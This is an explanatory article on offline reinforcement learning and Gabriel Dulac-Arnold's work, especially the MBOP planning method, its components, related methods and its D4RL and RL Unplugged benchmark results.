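# Gabriel Dulac-Arnold on Offline Reinforcement Learning and Model-Based Offline Planning (MBOP)

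## Why deployment calls for learning from fixed logs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. Usually the program learns by trial and error, either on the system it will control or on a simulator of it. In offline RL, it has to learn a new controller only from a fixed dataset, typically the logs of a human operator or an older controller. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold has argued, in papers he wrote at Google from 2019 on, that many real systems have to start this way. He and Arthur Argenson proposed a method for this setting, Model-Based Offline Planning (MBOP), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

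According to Google Research's undated staff profile, *Gabriel Dulac-Arnold*, Dulac-Arnold first joined Google at its AI laboratory DeepMind, where he used RL to reduce the energy use of Google's data centres. He then moved to Google Brain to work on what keeps RL out of real systems in general. Google merged the two labs in 2023, so the profile doesn't show his current post. His later papers lean towards robotics. The 2024 entries in dblp's bibliography *Gabriel Dulac-Arnold* concern robots that answer questions about long tasks and an agility test for four-legged robots.

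There is some doubt about whether the data-centre controller was RL. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, used neural networks to predict the effects of different cooling actions, and picked the settings that would use the least energy within the safety limits. A local control system checked those settings before applying them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the case off its list of confirmed RL deployments because including it would require a public primary source showing that the controller used RL and not "predictive control", the engineers' term for simulating ahead and choosing the best plan. The two are hard to separate, and MBOP itself plans with a learned model.

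"Safety" in this work has the engineering sense of keeping a machine from overheating, pressing too hard on something, draining its battery or hitting an obstacle. Another concern is the expense of letting a half-trained controller experiment on equipment that people depend on.

### A cooling plant as a learning problem

In several years of operator logs from a cooling plant, the *state* is what the sensors show at a given hour: outside temperature, heat load, water temperatures and which pumps are running. The *action* is what the operator sets in response. In two commercial buildings where researchers tested an RL controller with the building-management company Trane Technologies, the action was a twelve-dimensional vector of setpoints, together with on-off switches for equipment. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, here the negative of the energy used in that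 hour, with a heavy deduction if the hall overheats. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the operators' habits make up the *behaviour policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, for example over a day. Many algorithms multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

An online learner would run the plant itself, trying different settings and updating its policy as the energy readings came in. Many RL algorithms are "off-policy", which means they can learn from actions another policy chose. They reuse old experience from a buffer but keep adding new experience as they learn. In offline RL, the buffer is fixed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that anyone can turn an off-policy algorithm into an offline one by filling its buffer with logs and collecting no new samples,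 but that the result often does not work.

Owners have reasons to want offline learning to work. In the Trane buildings, the researchers trained the controller offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. The 2024 power-systems review reports that DeepThermal, a controller trained only on one to two years of operating history, significantly improved combustion efficiency after it was installed in four large coal-fired power plants in China.

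### Why ordinary value learning fails on logs

A common way to learn a policy is to learn values first. The function Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Given a good Q, the policy is simple: in each state, take the action with the highest value. Q-learning trains a neural network for this purpose by pulling Q(s, a), for every logged step, towards the target

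y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed and s′ the state that came next. The log supplies s, a, r and s′. It does not supply a′. The maximum runs over every action the plant allows in s′, including ones that no operator ever took.

Suppose that at 3 p.m. on hot days the operators have only ever set the chilled water to 7 or 8 °C. The network has correctly learned that the rest of the day will then use 50 or 48 units of energy, so the values are −50 and −48. Nobody has tried 14 °C at that hour, and it would overheat the hall. But the network returns a value for any input, and for 14 °C it happens to be −30, so the maximum is −30 instead of −48. Consider a logged step from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. that used 6 units. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, its target should be −6 − 48 = −54, but it comes out as −6 − 30 = −36. The 2 p.m. action now looks 18 units better than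 it was, and since that value enters the target for 1 p.m., the error spreads to the values for earlier hours.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network's estimates for untried actions can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum selects those that are too high, and repeated updates spread the error. Online learning has the same bias, but it can correct the error by trying the action. An online controller that overrated 14 °C would eventually choose that setting, the hall would overheat, and the large penalty recorded in the buffer would lower the estimate. An offline learner never receives that data, so its finished policy recommends 14 °C on the first day of deployment.

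*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) finds that the usual stabilising techniques of online RL reduce this overestimation only slightly. These include double Q-learning (two value estimates used to check each other), target networks (slower-changing copies of the network) and large amounts of data. Offline methods either keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy or deliberately learn low values. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing the targets from actions whose value estimates are less uncertain.

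Overrated actions are one symptom of *distribution shift*, the gap between the states and actions in the logs and those the new policy meets. Unfamiliar states cause trouble even for methods that don't estimate values. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with pure imitation, under the generous assumption that the logs give the best action for every state they contain. The learned policy runs for H steps and errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the logs. If it learned from the logs alone, the best available guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If it could also visit the states it reaches by itself and learn the right action there, the guarantee grows with Hε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, and ignoring a constant, the bound is 100 mistakes (one at every step) when learning from logs alone, compared with one mistake when the policy can also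 learn from the states it reaches. The bound is so much higher because one mistake can take the policy into a state the logs don't cover, where the 1% error rate no longer holds, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. This is a worst case, and a mistake does much less harm in a plant that drifts back to normal by itself.

The learner may also have no way to discover a cheap way of running the plant if the logs never show one. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data cover the high-reward regions well enough, but they concede that nobody knows how to state that condition so that it guarantees a near-optimal policy.

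### Nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold set out his view of the whole field in a 2019 workshop paper with two DeepMind colleagues. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, blame the slow uptake of RL on the distance between research set-ups and working systems, and they divide that distance into nine challenges:

1. learning offline from the fixed logs of another controller;
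2. learning on the real system from few samples;
3. states and actions with many continuous dimensions;
4. safety constraints that the controller should never, or only rarely, violate;
5. conditions the sensors do not show, such as wear in a pump, which look like drift or noise;
6. rewards that the owner has not pinned down, that mix several goals, or that must account for bad cases as well as the average;
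7. operators who want to understand what the policy is doing;
8. decisions at the speed of the system, from milliseconds to minutes;
9. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

A good simulator would ease several of these, especially the offline one, because a learner could explore without risk. But the paper argues that good simulators are rare. A data-centre cooling plant is too complex to model properly, and the objects a robot arm might have to assemble are too varied to model individually. Levine and colleagues view simulation somewhat more favourably. They call training in a simulator and transferring the result to the real machine pragmatic and often effective, though they also see its popularity as a sign of how poor the offline methods were.

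Without a simulator, the data must come from the plant, where the challenges start to make each other worse. There is often only one plant, and a single time step lasts an hour on some systems and months on others. The caution that rules out experiments also means that operators explore very little, so their logs may cover only a small part of the state space, which makes distribution shift worse.

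Other researchers soon began using the list. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) expanded it in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*. They complained that researchers had proposed many remedies for the individual challenges, with positive results, but had tested them mostly in simulation.

### From old logs to a first deployment

For the offline challenge, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a dataset D logged from the existing controller, π_B. A training algorithm uses D to produce a first policy, π_0. The owners let π_0 run the system for a while, and its logs provide the data to train π_1. Then π_1 runs the system and provides the data for π_2. The engineers may mix in older data at any round, and the paper leaves the choice of training algorithm open.

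This is looser than the strict definition of offline RL, in which the dataset never changes. Each round of training is offline, but the series as a whole does interact with the plant, and it can correct an overrated action: if π_0 sets 14 °C, the data for π_1 will show what happened. The price is a full deployment of a bad policy, and few owners would pay it twice. So the weight falls on π_0, the one policy in the series that has nothing behind it except someone else's logs. The paper gives its quality a name, warm-start performance:

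J_start = R(Train(D))

Here Train(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from the old controller's logs, and R is this policy's return. Owners usually require a minimum level of performance, so whether they grant access at all often depends on J_start. An algorithm that would be excellent by its tenth round is of no use if π_0 falls below that level. The paper recommends measuring J_start on logs of different sizes and from behaviour policies of different quality, because practitioners can seldom choose either.

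Measuring R directly means running the policy, which the owner has not yet agreed to. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates R from the logs instead. The simplest technique is importance sampling, which weights each logged outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. If the operators chose 8 °C with probability 0.3 and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.9, that hour gets a weight of 3. Over a day of 24 such decisions the weights multiply, so a day on which the operators agreed with the new policy every hour gets a weight of about 280 billion. Hardly any logged days will be like that, and one that was would dominate the estimate. Importance sampling also can't evaluate actions the operators never took, because the logs contain no outcomes for them.

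The direct method learns a model of how the system responds and runs the new policy inside it. This method can handle actions the operators seldom took, but its estimates are only as good as the model, which was learned from the same narrow logs. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and using the reweighted logs to correct its errors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues regard this as the best of both, but note that with every such method, evaluation gets harder as the new policy moves away from the old one. This matters because a policy that barely differs from what the operators do is hardly worth installing, and the logs hold the least evidence about a policy that promises large savings by doing something new.

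### A test on simulated machines

Dulac-Arnold and six co-authors quantified the challenges in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020; journal version 2021). The offline experiments used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid walk. To produce logs from a decent but imperfect controller, the team trained three agents online with the DMPO algorithm and took snapshots at roughly 75% of their final performance. The logs came in three sizes, ranging from 100 to 500 episodes for the cart-pole and the quadruped and from 4,000 to 20,000 for the humanoid.

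Two algorithms then learned from these logs. One was D4PG, a standard off-policy method, with the logs as its frozen buffer. The other, Critic Regularized Regression (CRR), came from offline research. It imitates the logged actions, but only those that its value estimate rates as better than the policy's average. (One sentence of the journal text calls this algorithm ABM; the description of the set-up and the captions have CRR.)

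D4PG failed to learn on every task. CRR reached a decent level on the walker and the quadruped but failed on the cart-pole and the humanoid. This difference is consistent with the account of overrated actions, since CRR copies logged actions and D4PG can favor actions outside the logs, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The amount of data made little difference. The authors suggest that even the smallest logs may have been ample for an algorithm like CRR, but this does not explain why it failed on two tasks, including the cart-pole, the simplest of the four machines.

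The team then repeated the experiment with an "easy" mixture of the other challenges: short delays, some noise, sensors that occasionally stick or drop out, ten extra state dimensions and small changes in the physics. Only CRR on the quadruped learned anything useful, and it remained well short of optimal. The poor results were partly due to the logs, because the mixture had also hurt the online agents that generated them. DMPO's average score fell from 978 to 474 on the walker and from 998 to 568 on the quadruped. On the humanoid it fell from 788 to about 1, so the team dropped that task. The offline algorithms therefore had to learn to control a harder system from the logs of weaker agents, as they would at a poorly maintained plant.

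Despite these results, the authors most want to see progress in offline learning, because most large systems have plenty of logs and "little to no tolerance for exploratory actions". They give data-centre cooling and robotics as examples. By October 2020, Dulac-Arnold was proposing to learn a model from the logs and control the system by planning with it. In the abstract of a talk, which Stojic (2020) posted in *Challenges of real-world RL*, he grants that policies learned directly from data, without a model of the system, tend to perform better. He prefers planning with a model because those policies are opaque, hard to command from outside and awkward to build into a larger system.

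## How MBOP chooses an action

Each time MBOP needs an action, it simulates a batch of possible futures in a model learned from the logs and computes the action from them, rather than training a new policy and deploying it. This is a form of *model-predictive control* (MPC), which process engineers have used since the 1970s. The controller plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action of the plan, reads the new state and plans again. Because every plan starts from a measured state, prediction errors can build up within one plan but do not carry over into the next.

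### Three learned functions

All the learning happens beforehand, on the logs. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, train three functions:

- The *dynamics model* f_m takes a state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next state.
- The *cloned policy* f_b takes a state and the previous action, and predicts what the behaviour policy would do next. Learning to imitate logged actions in this way is called behaviour cloning.
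- The *fixed-horizon value function* f_R takes a state and the previous action, and estimates the return over a set number of further steps, H.

Each function is an *ensemble*, meaning several networks that learn from the same data but start from different weights. Training minimises the squared error between the networks' outputs and the logged values. The networks are small, with two layers of 500 units, and most experiments used three per ensemble. On two tasks, the lowest-scoring episodes were dropped before training f_b and f_R, but f_m was trained on all the data. That makes sense, because a dynamics model can learn as much about the system from a bad action as from a good one, while a cloned policy would learn to repeat the bad one.

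MBOP uses a fixed horizon to avoid *bootstrapping*, which means learning from the network's own estimates. Bootstrapping is how Q-learning spread the error about 14 °C to earlier hours in the cooling plant. The target for f_R is the sum of the next H rewards in the log, so it contains no estimates and untried actions can't affect it. If H is 3 and the plant used 6, 7 and 8 units of energy in the three hours from 2 p.m., the target is −21.

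f_R estimates only the behaviour policy's return over the next H steps, and a better controller might achieve a much higher return. f_R can also be wrong about unfamiliar states that come up during planning, but those errors don't feed back into its training.

### One control step

The planner keeps its previous plan, T, which is a list of H actions. At each control step it does the following:

1. It reads the current state and starts N simulated trajectories from it. The experiments used between 100 and 1,000. Each trajectory gets one ensemble member, l, and keeps it to the end.
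2. It draws an action from the cloned policy and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ: a_t = f_b^l(s_t, a_{t−1}) + ε.
3. It mixes that action with the one the previous plan had for the same moment: A_t = (1 − β)a_t + βT_t.
4. It uses member l of the dynamics model to predict the next state from s_t and A_t.
5. It adds the predicted reward to the trajectory's return R, after averaging the prediction over all members of the ensemble.
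6. After H repetitions of steps 2 to 5, it adds the estimate of f_R for the final state, again averaged over all members.
7. It combines the N trajectories into a new plan, giving more weight to those with higher returns: T_t = Σ exp(κR_n)A_{n,t} / Σ exp(κR_n), where the sums run over the trajectories n.
8. It executes the first action of the new plan and goes back to step 1.

Keeping one ensemble member per trajectory makes each trajectory a consistent guess about how the system behaves. Averaging the rewards across networks reduces the effect of any single network's overestimates. Adding f_R at the end accounts for rewards beyond the simulated steps, so H can be short. After tuning, H ranged from 2 steps on some tasks to 64 on the cart-pole.

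A larger β makes the plan change more slowly. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested MBOP on two public collections of logged data, setting β to 0.2 for tasks from RL Unplugged and to 0 for tasks from D4RL. With β at 0, the old plan is used only to give the cloned policy the previous action.

Suppose the planner samples only three trajectories, with returns of 10, 9 and 7. Their first actions set a valve, which runs from −1 to 1, to 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. With κ = 1, the weights are e^10, e^9 and e^7, each divided by their sum, or about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The valve setting is then 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 0.4, which is about 0.39.

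| κ | Weights of the three trajectories | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.49 |

At κ = 0, the returns have no effect and the planner takes a plain average. As κ grows, the action approaches 0.5, the best trajectory's action. No single value of κ works well for every task, because κ multiplies the raw return. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying κ by ten. The tuned values ranged from 0.01 to 37.5.

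### Where the parts came from

Most of this procedure existed before MBOP. The exponential weighting comes from a planner called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) describe MPPI in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, and they designed it to sample many trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor.

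*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced ensembles of neural networks to this kind of planning with a method called PETS. Each PETS network predicts a distribution over next states, and the planner scores a sequence of actions by running it through the networks. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched the final performance of two well-known methods that learn without a model, using 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other.

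MBOP builds directly on PDDM, which Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues (2019) presented in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. Like MBOP, PDDM combines an ensemble with exponential weighting and averages the predicted rewards over the ensemble's members. With less than four hours of real-world data, PDDM learned to make a 24-joint robot hand rotate two balls in its palm. In this task, the hand barely moved when κ made the weighting too soft, and it moved aggressively and often dropped the balls when κ made the weighting too hard.

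Unlike PDDM, which learns online and can correct its model as it goes, MBOP learns only from logged data. It generates candidate actions by adding noise to the cloned policy's choice, whereas PDDM adds noise to the previous plan. PDDM also smooths its noise from one step to the next, but Argenson and Dulac-Arnold found no advantage in this and drew MBOP's noise independently at each step.

The idea of adding a value estimate to the end of a plan comes from POLO (*Plan Online, Learn Offline*), by Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018). In one test, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. Planning alone with a short horizon got it to sit up quickly but never found the movements for standing. The humanoid stood up consistently when a learned value function was added to the end of the plan.

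Lowrey and colleagues also give a bound that shows why planning before using the value function helps. If the value estimates are wrong by at most ε, choosing actions by value alone can lower the return by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Planning H steps first reduces this maximum loss to 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H). With γ = 0.99, it falls from 198ε to about 24ε at H = 8. But the bound assumes an accurate model, which POLO had because it planned in the simulator itself. With a learned model, every simulated step adds some error. Nagabandi and colleagues found that very long horizons hurt performance for this reason, while very short ones made the planner greedy. POLO's value function also bootstraps, because its targets include its own estimate of the state at the end of a plan.

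The idea of using a policy to guide the search comes from *Exploring Model-based Planning with Policy Networks* (Wang and Ba, 2019). Wang and Ba thought that searching among random action sequences was inefficient in complex systems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes two versions of their method, POPLIN. In one, a cloned policy proposes a sequence of actions and the planner searches near it for a better one. In the other, the planner searches over the weights of the policy network. POPLIN has no value function at the end of the plan, and Wang and Ba did not show that it works offline.

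MBOP combines a cloned policy, a value function without bootstrapping and a learned model in a planner that never interacts with the system during training. "Model-Based Offline Planning" claims novelty for the combination, not for the parts.

### A planner without an uncertainty penalty

Two other methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, also learn an ensemble of dynamics models from logs. An RL algorithm then trains a policy inside the learned model, and only the finished policy runs on the real system. The policy could learn to exploit errors in the model, so both methods penalise it for going where the model is unreliable.

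Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets its weight. In practice u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. If u is never below the true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real return. This is useful when the owner won't allow a trial run. It also implies that the trained policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better, since the model is fairly accurate wherever the behaviour policy went. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version of u has no such guarantee.

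In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a hard threshold instead. If any two networks disagree about the next state by more than this threshold, the simulated episode enters an artificial state called HALT, where the policy receives a large negative reward and cannot leave. Yu and colleagues see their softer penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

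Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without the HALT safeguard. These did surprisingly well, often matching earlier offline methods that used no model. But on three of the four simulated robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model. With HALT, learning stayed stable. Penalties of this kind are still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an offline model must not predict high rewards in regions where it has no data.

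MBOP has no such penalty. It could measure how much the networks in its ensemble disagree, but it only averages their predictions. Three networks that predict rewards of 9, 10 and 11 give the same average as three that predict 0, 10 and 20, although the second average is much less trustworthy.

In the valve example, suppose the model wrongly predicts a return of 12 instead of 7 for the third trajectory. With κ = 1, the action changes from 0.39 to −0.27, and the valve turns the wrong way. If the planner deducted 5 from that trajectory's predicted return to account for uncertainty, the action would go back to 0.39.

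Only the cloned policy keeps MBOP's plans near the data. Every candidate action is roughly what the operators would have done, plus some noise, and the weighted average of the candidates can't fall outside their range. If the operators always chose 7 or 8 °C and σ is small, the planner will practically never simulate 14 °C, so the model's prediction for it doesn't matter.

### When the cloned policy is enough

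This protection works best when the logs come from one controller that acts consistently. The cloned policy is then accurate, the model has plenty of data on similar actions, and the planner can look for small improvements. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold have this case in mind and expect many systems to have an operator whose control is fairly consistent but not optimal. They acknowledge that MBOP does worse when the logs are random or mix several ways of acting.

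Mixed logs cause trouble because of the squared error. Suppose one shift at the cooling plant always sets the water to 6 °C and the other always sets it to 12 °C, in the same conditions. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 9 °C. All members of the ensemble will learn roughly the same average, so having several doesn't help. If σ is 0.5 °C, both real settings are six standard deviations away and the planner will almost never try them. The predicted action is meant to keep the plan near the logs, but here it makes the planner rely on the model around 9 °C, where there is no data.

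f_b also receives the previous action, which can help here. If the last setting was 6 °C, the next is probably 6 °C too, and the network can learn that. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021) agree in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* that this input improves imitation when the logs come from one policy or a few, but they think it can do harm when the logs are very diverse.

The cloned policy also restricts only the actions, so a long plan can still reach states far from the logged data, just as pure imitation can. MOPO's penalty depends on the state as well as the action, so it can rise when a plan reaches such states.

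Zhan and colleagues mainly object that MBOP is too cautious. A dynamics model can be accurate where data is scarce if the system behaves simply there, and a planner that stays close to the behavior in the data will miss good actions in those places. In MBOP, only the noise level σ controls this trade-off. Raising it widens the search but weakens the method's only safeguard, which is staying close to that behavior. Zhan and colleagues' method searches more widely and discards trajectories on which the ensemble's predictions differ too much, a check that MBOP lacks.

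### Which models are good for planning

Dulac-Arnold also co-wrote *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021), a study of how to build dynamics models for planners. It compared planning with models trained on fixed datasets from five simulated tasks to planning with the simulator itself. Each dataset had 500 episodes from an agent at five stages of training, ranging from random movement to expert control. The planner used the learned model without a cloned policy or value function.

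On four tasks, including controlling a walker and swinging a ball into a cup, planning with the learned models did almost as well as planning with the simulator. Several designs worked about equally well. For models that predict a single next state, it was important to train on several steps at once. The model predicts a state, predicts the next one from its own prediction, and so on, and training reduces the error over the whole sequence. Sequences of three to five steps worked best, even though the planner looked 19 to 125 steps ahead. Larger ensembles also helped, but going beyond five networks added little, and even a single network did not fail completely.

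Every model failed on the fifth task, a humanoid. The planner found sequences of actions that made the simulated body float in mid-air. Similarly, in the ball and cup task, the planner often tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted this collision correctly when it was given the actions. The error appeared only when a planner searched for high rewards, because the search found the rare sequences for which the model was wrong. This happened even with ensembles, and the team concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent it.

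Lutter and colleagues also found that prediction error is a poor guide to how well a model will work in a planner. Training on longer sequences kept lowering the error even after the planner's results started getting worse. In the ball task, only a coarse time step gave high rewards, even though its error was ten times larger than with finer steps. This is a problem for offline work, where engineers have only logs. They can easily measure prediction error on held-out data, but they can't rely on it to choose which of two models to plan with.

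These findings raise doubts about MBOP's model, which is usually an ensemble of three networks trained to predict one step at a time. But MBOP mostly plans over shorter horizons, and its cloned policy keeps the search away from unusual actions, both of which weaken those doubts. Lutter and colleagues did not test a planner with these features.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a model that learns from logs by feeding its predictions back into itself over several steps, and adds a MOPO-style penalty for uncertainty. The paper reports that the method works on real robots. Like MOPO, the method trains a policy inside the model rather than planning at every step.

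## How well MBOP performed on benchmark tasks

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested MBOP only on simulated machines. They trained it on logs from RL Unplugged and D4RL, both released in 2020, then ran it in the simulator to measure its true return.

A real plant would be a more convincing test, but it makes a poor public benchmark. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) explain in *D4RL* that a new policy must be scored either by running it on the real system, which is hard to standardise and share, or by off-policy evaluation, which is not reliable enough. They cite a 2017 ad-placement contest in which off-policy evaluation could not statistically separate the top entries from the baseline, despite an unprecedentedly large dataset.

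### The two collections of logs

MBOP was tested on cart-pole, walker and quadruped tasks from *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which Dulac-Arnold co-wrote with fifteen others. The tests left out the delays, noise and faults that these tasks can include. The logs came from a policy at about 70% of full performance, which left room for improvement. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and earns at most 1,000 points. Even a very good cart-pole controller scores less than that, because it earns little until the pole is up.

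The main D4RL tasks are three simulated runners: halfcheetah, hopper (which has one leg) and walker2d. Each has four kinds of logs:

- *random* logs come from an untrained policy;
- *medium* logs come from a policy whose training stopped early;
- *mixed* logs, which D4RL now calls medium-replay, hold everything recorded during training up to the medium level;
- *medium-expert* logs combine equal amounts of data from an expert and a weaker policy.

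MBOP stays close to the behaviour policy, and Fu and colleagues expected that such methods might fail when the logs contain poor episodes.

### Learning from a few minutes of data

On RL Unplugged, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold cut the logs into smaller samples and compared MBOP with its own cloned policy acting alone.

| Task | Steps of data | Cloned policy | MBOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5,000 | 229 | 803 |
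| Cart-pole | 500,000 | 612 | 846 |
| Quadruped | 5,000 | 796 | 974 |
| Quadruped | 500,000 | 973 | 995 |
| Walker | 10,000 | 245 | 251 |
| Walker | 23,000 | 617 | 679 |
| Walker | 250,000 | 687 | 845 |
| Walker | 5,000,000 | 760 | 909 |

MBOP came close to its best score on both cart-pole and quadruped with only 5,000 steps of data for each task. That is five episodes, or about 50 seconds of cart-pole and 100 seconds of quadruped. The result is impressive because in Dulac-Arnold's earlier experiments, CRR had failed on the cart-pole with at least 100 episodes from a similarly imperfect policy. However, the two tests did not use identical logs.

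The walker task is harder. With 10,000 steps of data, planning barely improved on behavior cloning. With 23,000 steps, or about ten minutes of data, MBOP reached what Argenson and Dulac-Arnold call a reasonable policy, but its 62-point lead over cloning was small compared with a standard deviation of 200. The lead grew to about 150 points with more data, presumably because the dynamics model became accurate enough for planning to help.

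### Results on D4RL

For D4RL, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold trained MBOP from five random seeds and ran 20 episodes with each. They took the scores for MOPO and MBPO from the MOPO paper. Both methods train a policy inside a learned model, but MBPO has no penalty for uncertainty. A score of 100 matches an expert. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Logs | Task | Cloned policy | MBOP | MOPO | MBPO |
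|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | halfcheetah | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.3 ± 4.0 | 31.9 ± 2.8 | 30.7 ± 3.9 |
| Random | hopper | 9.0 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.3 | 13.3 ± 1.6 | 4.5 ± 6.0 |
| Random | walker2d | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 8.1 ± 5.5 | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 8.6 ± 8.1 |
| Medium | halfcheetah | 35.0 ± 2.5 | 44.6 ± 0.8 | 40.2 ± 2.7 | 28.3 ± 22.7 |
| Medium | hopper | 48.1 ± 26.2 | 48.8 ± 26.8 | 26.5 ± 3.7 | 4.9 ± 3.3 |
| Medium | walker2d | 15.4 ± 24.7 | 41.0 ± 29.4 | 14.0 ± 10.1 | 12.7 ± 7.6 |
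| Mixed | halfcheetah | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 42.3 ± 0.9 | 54.0 ± 2.6 | 47.3 ± 12.6 |
| Mixed | hopper | 9.5 ± 6.9 | 12.4 ± 5.8 | 92.5 ± 6.3 | 49.8 ± 30.4 |
| Mixed | walker2d | 11.5 ± 7.3 | 9.7 ± 5.3 | 42.7 ± 8.3 | 22.2 ± 12.7 |
| Medium-expert | halfcheetah | 90.8 ± 26.9 | 105.9 ± 17.8 | 57.9 ± 24.8 | 9.7 ± 9.5 |
| Medium-expert | hopper | 15.0 ± 8.7 | 55.1 ± 44.3 | 51.7 ± 42.9 | 56.0 ± 34.5 |
| Medium-expert | walker2d | 65.5 ± 40.2 | 70.2 ± 36.2 | 55.0 ± 19.1 | 7.6 ± 3.7 |

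MBOP has a higher mean score than MOPO on all six medium and medium-expert datasets and a lower one on all six random and mixed datasets. MBOP averages 61 on the medium and medium-expert datasets and 15 on the random and mixed ones, while MOPO averages about 41 on both groups. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how the data was collected. Zhan and colleagues report somewhat different scores for MOPO, but they show the same pattern.

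Several of MBOP's leads are small compared with the spread between runs. On hopper with medium logs, planning added only 0.7 points to cloning. On hopper with medium-expert logs, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 44, so some runs probably went very well while others ended in an early fall. An owner deciding whether to allow a first deployment would care about those falls as much as about the mean.

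The hopper results also show that mixing controllers can make imitation worse. Cloning scored 48 on the medium logs but only 15 on the medium-expert logs, although half of that data came from an expert. On walker2d the expert data helped, and cloning rose from 15 to 66. Cloning can still work with two controllers when the state indicates which one to copy, for example because the expert runs faster.

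The scores themselves need a small correction. D4RL's formula is

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

but the published MBOP scores seem to leave out the random return. On halfcheetah, the raw return divided by the score is always about 121, which would not happen if something had been subtracted first. The effect is minor. A random halfcheetah policy has a return of around −280, against about 12,100 for the expert, so the 6.3 on random logs would become about 8.4. The higher scores would change less, and no ranking in the table would change.

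### Which parts do the work

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold also ran MBOP without its cloned policy, without its value function, and without either. How much each part matters depends on the task. On the cart-pole with 5,000 steps of data, the planner still scored 727 without either part, so most of its performance came from the dynamics model. On the walker with 23,000 steps, MBOP's score fell from 679 to 103 without the cloned policy. Without only the value function, it fell to 618, no better than cloning alone.

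With enough data, MBOP can perform nearly as well without its cloned policy. On the quadruped task, removing the policy lowered the score from 974 to 562 with 5,000 steps of data, but only from 995 to 994 with 500,000.

The drop was largest on D4RL. On halfcheetah with medium-expert logs, the raw return was 12,851 for the full method, 7,220 without the value function and −334 without the cloned policy. The last comparison is harsh, because the version without a cloned policy kept the full method's settings, including a two-step planning horizon, and had to find good actions by adding modest noise with no policy's actions to start from. The version without a value function got a 40-step horizon to compensate.

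A cloned policy can help the planner even when it performs badly by itself. On halfcheetah with mixed logs, cloning alone had a return of −6, while MBOP reached 5,135. On walker2d with random logs, the cloned policy lowered MBOP's return from 485 to 371, though both returns are tiny compared with an expert's.

Planning also helps little when the logs are already excellent. In one D4RL task, a simulated 24-joint hand opens a door, and the logs come from an expert. With a million data points, behavior cloning had a return of 3,004 and MBOP 2,910. That difference is well within the spread of returns, but MBOP's returns varied four times as much as cloning's.

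### Dropping the worst episodes

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold describe the gain from dropping the worst quadruped and walker episodes as slight. Their own appendix shows that it was sometimes enormous:

| Task | Steps of data | All episodes | Top 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 5,000 | 960 | 897 |
| Quadruped | 25,000 | 115 | 973 |
| Quadruped | 100,000 | 547 | 987 |
| Quadruped | 500,000 | 991 | 995 |
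| Walker | 50,000 | 770 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,000,000 | 863 | 909 |

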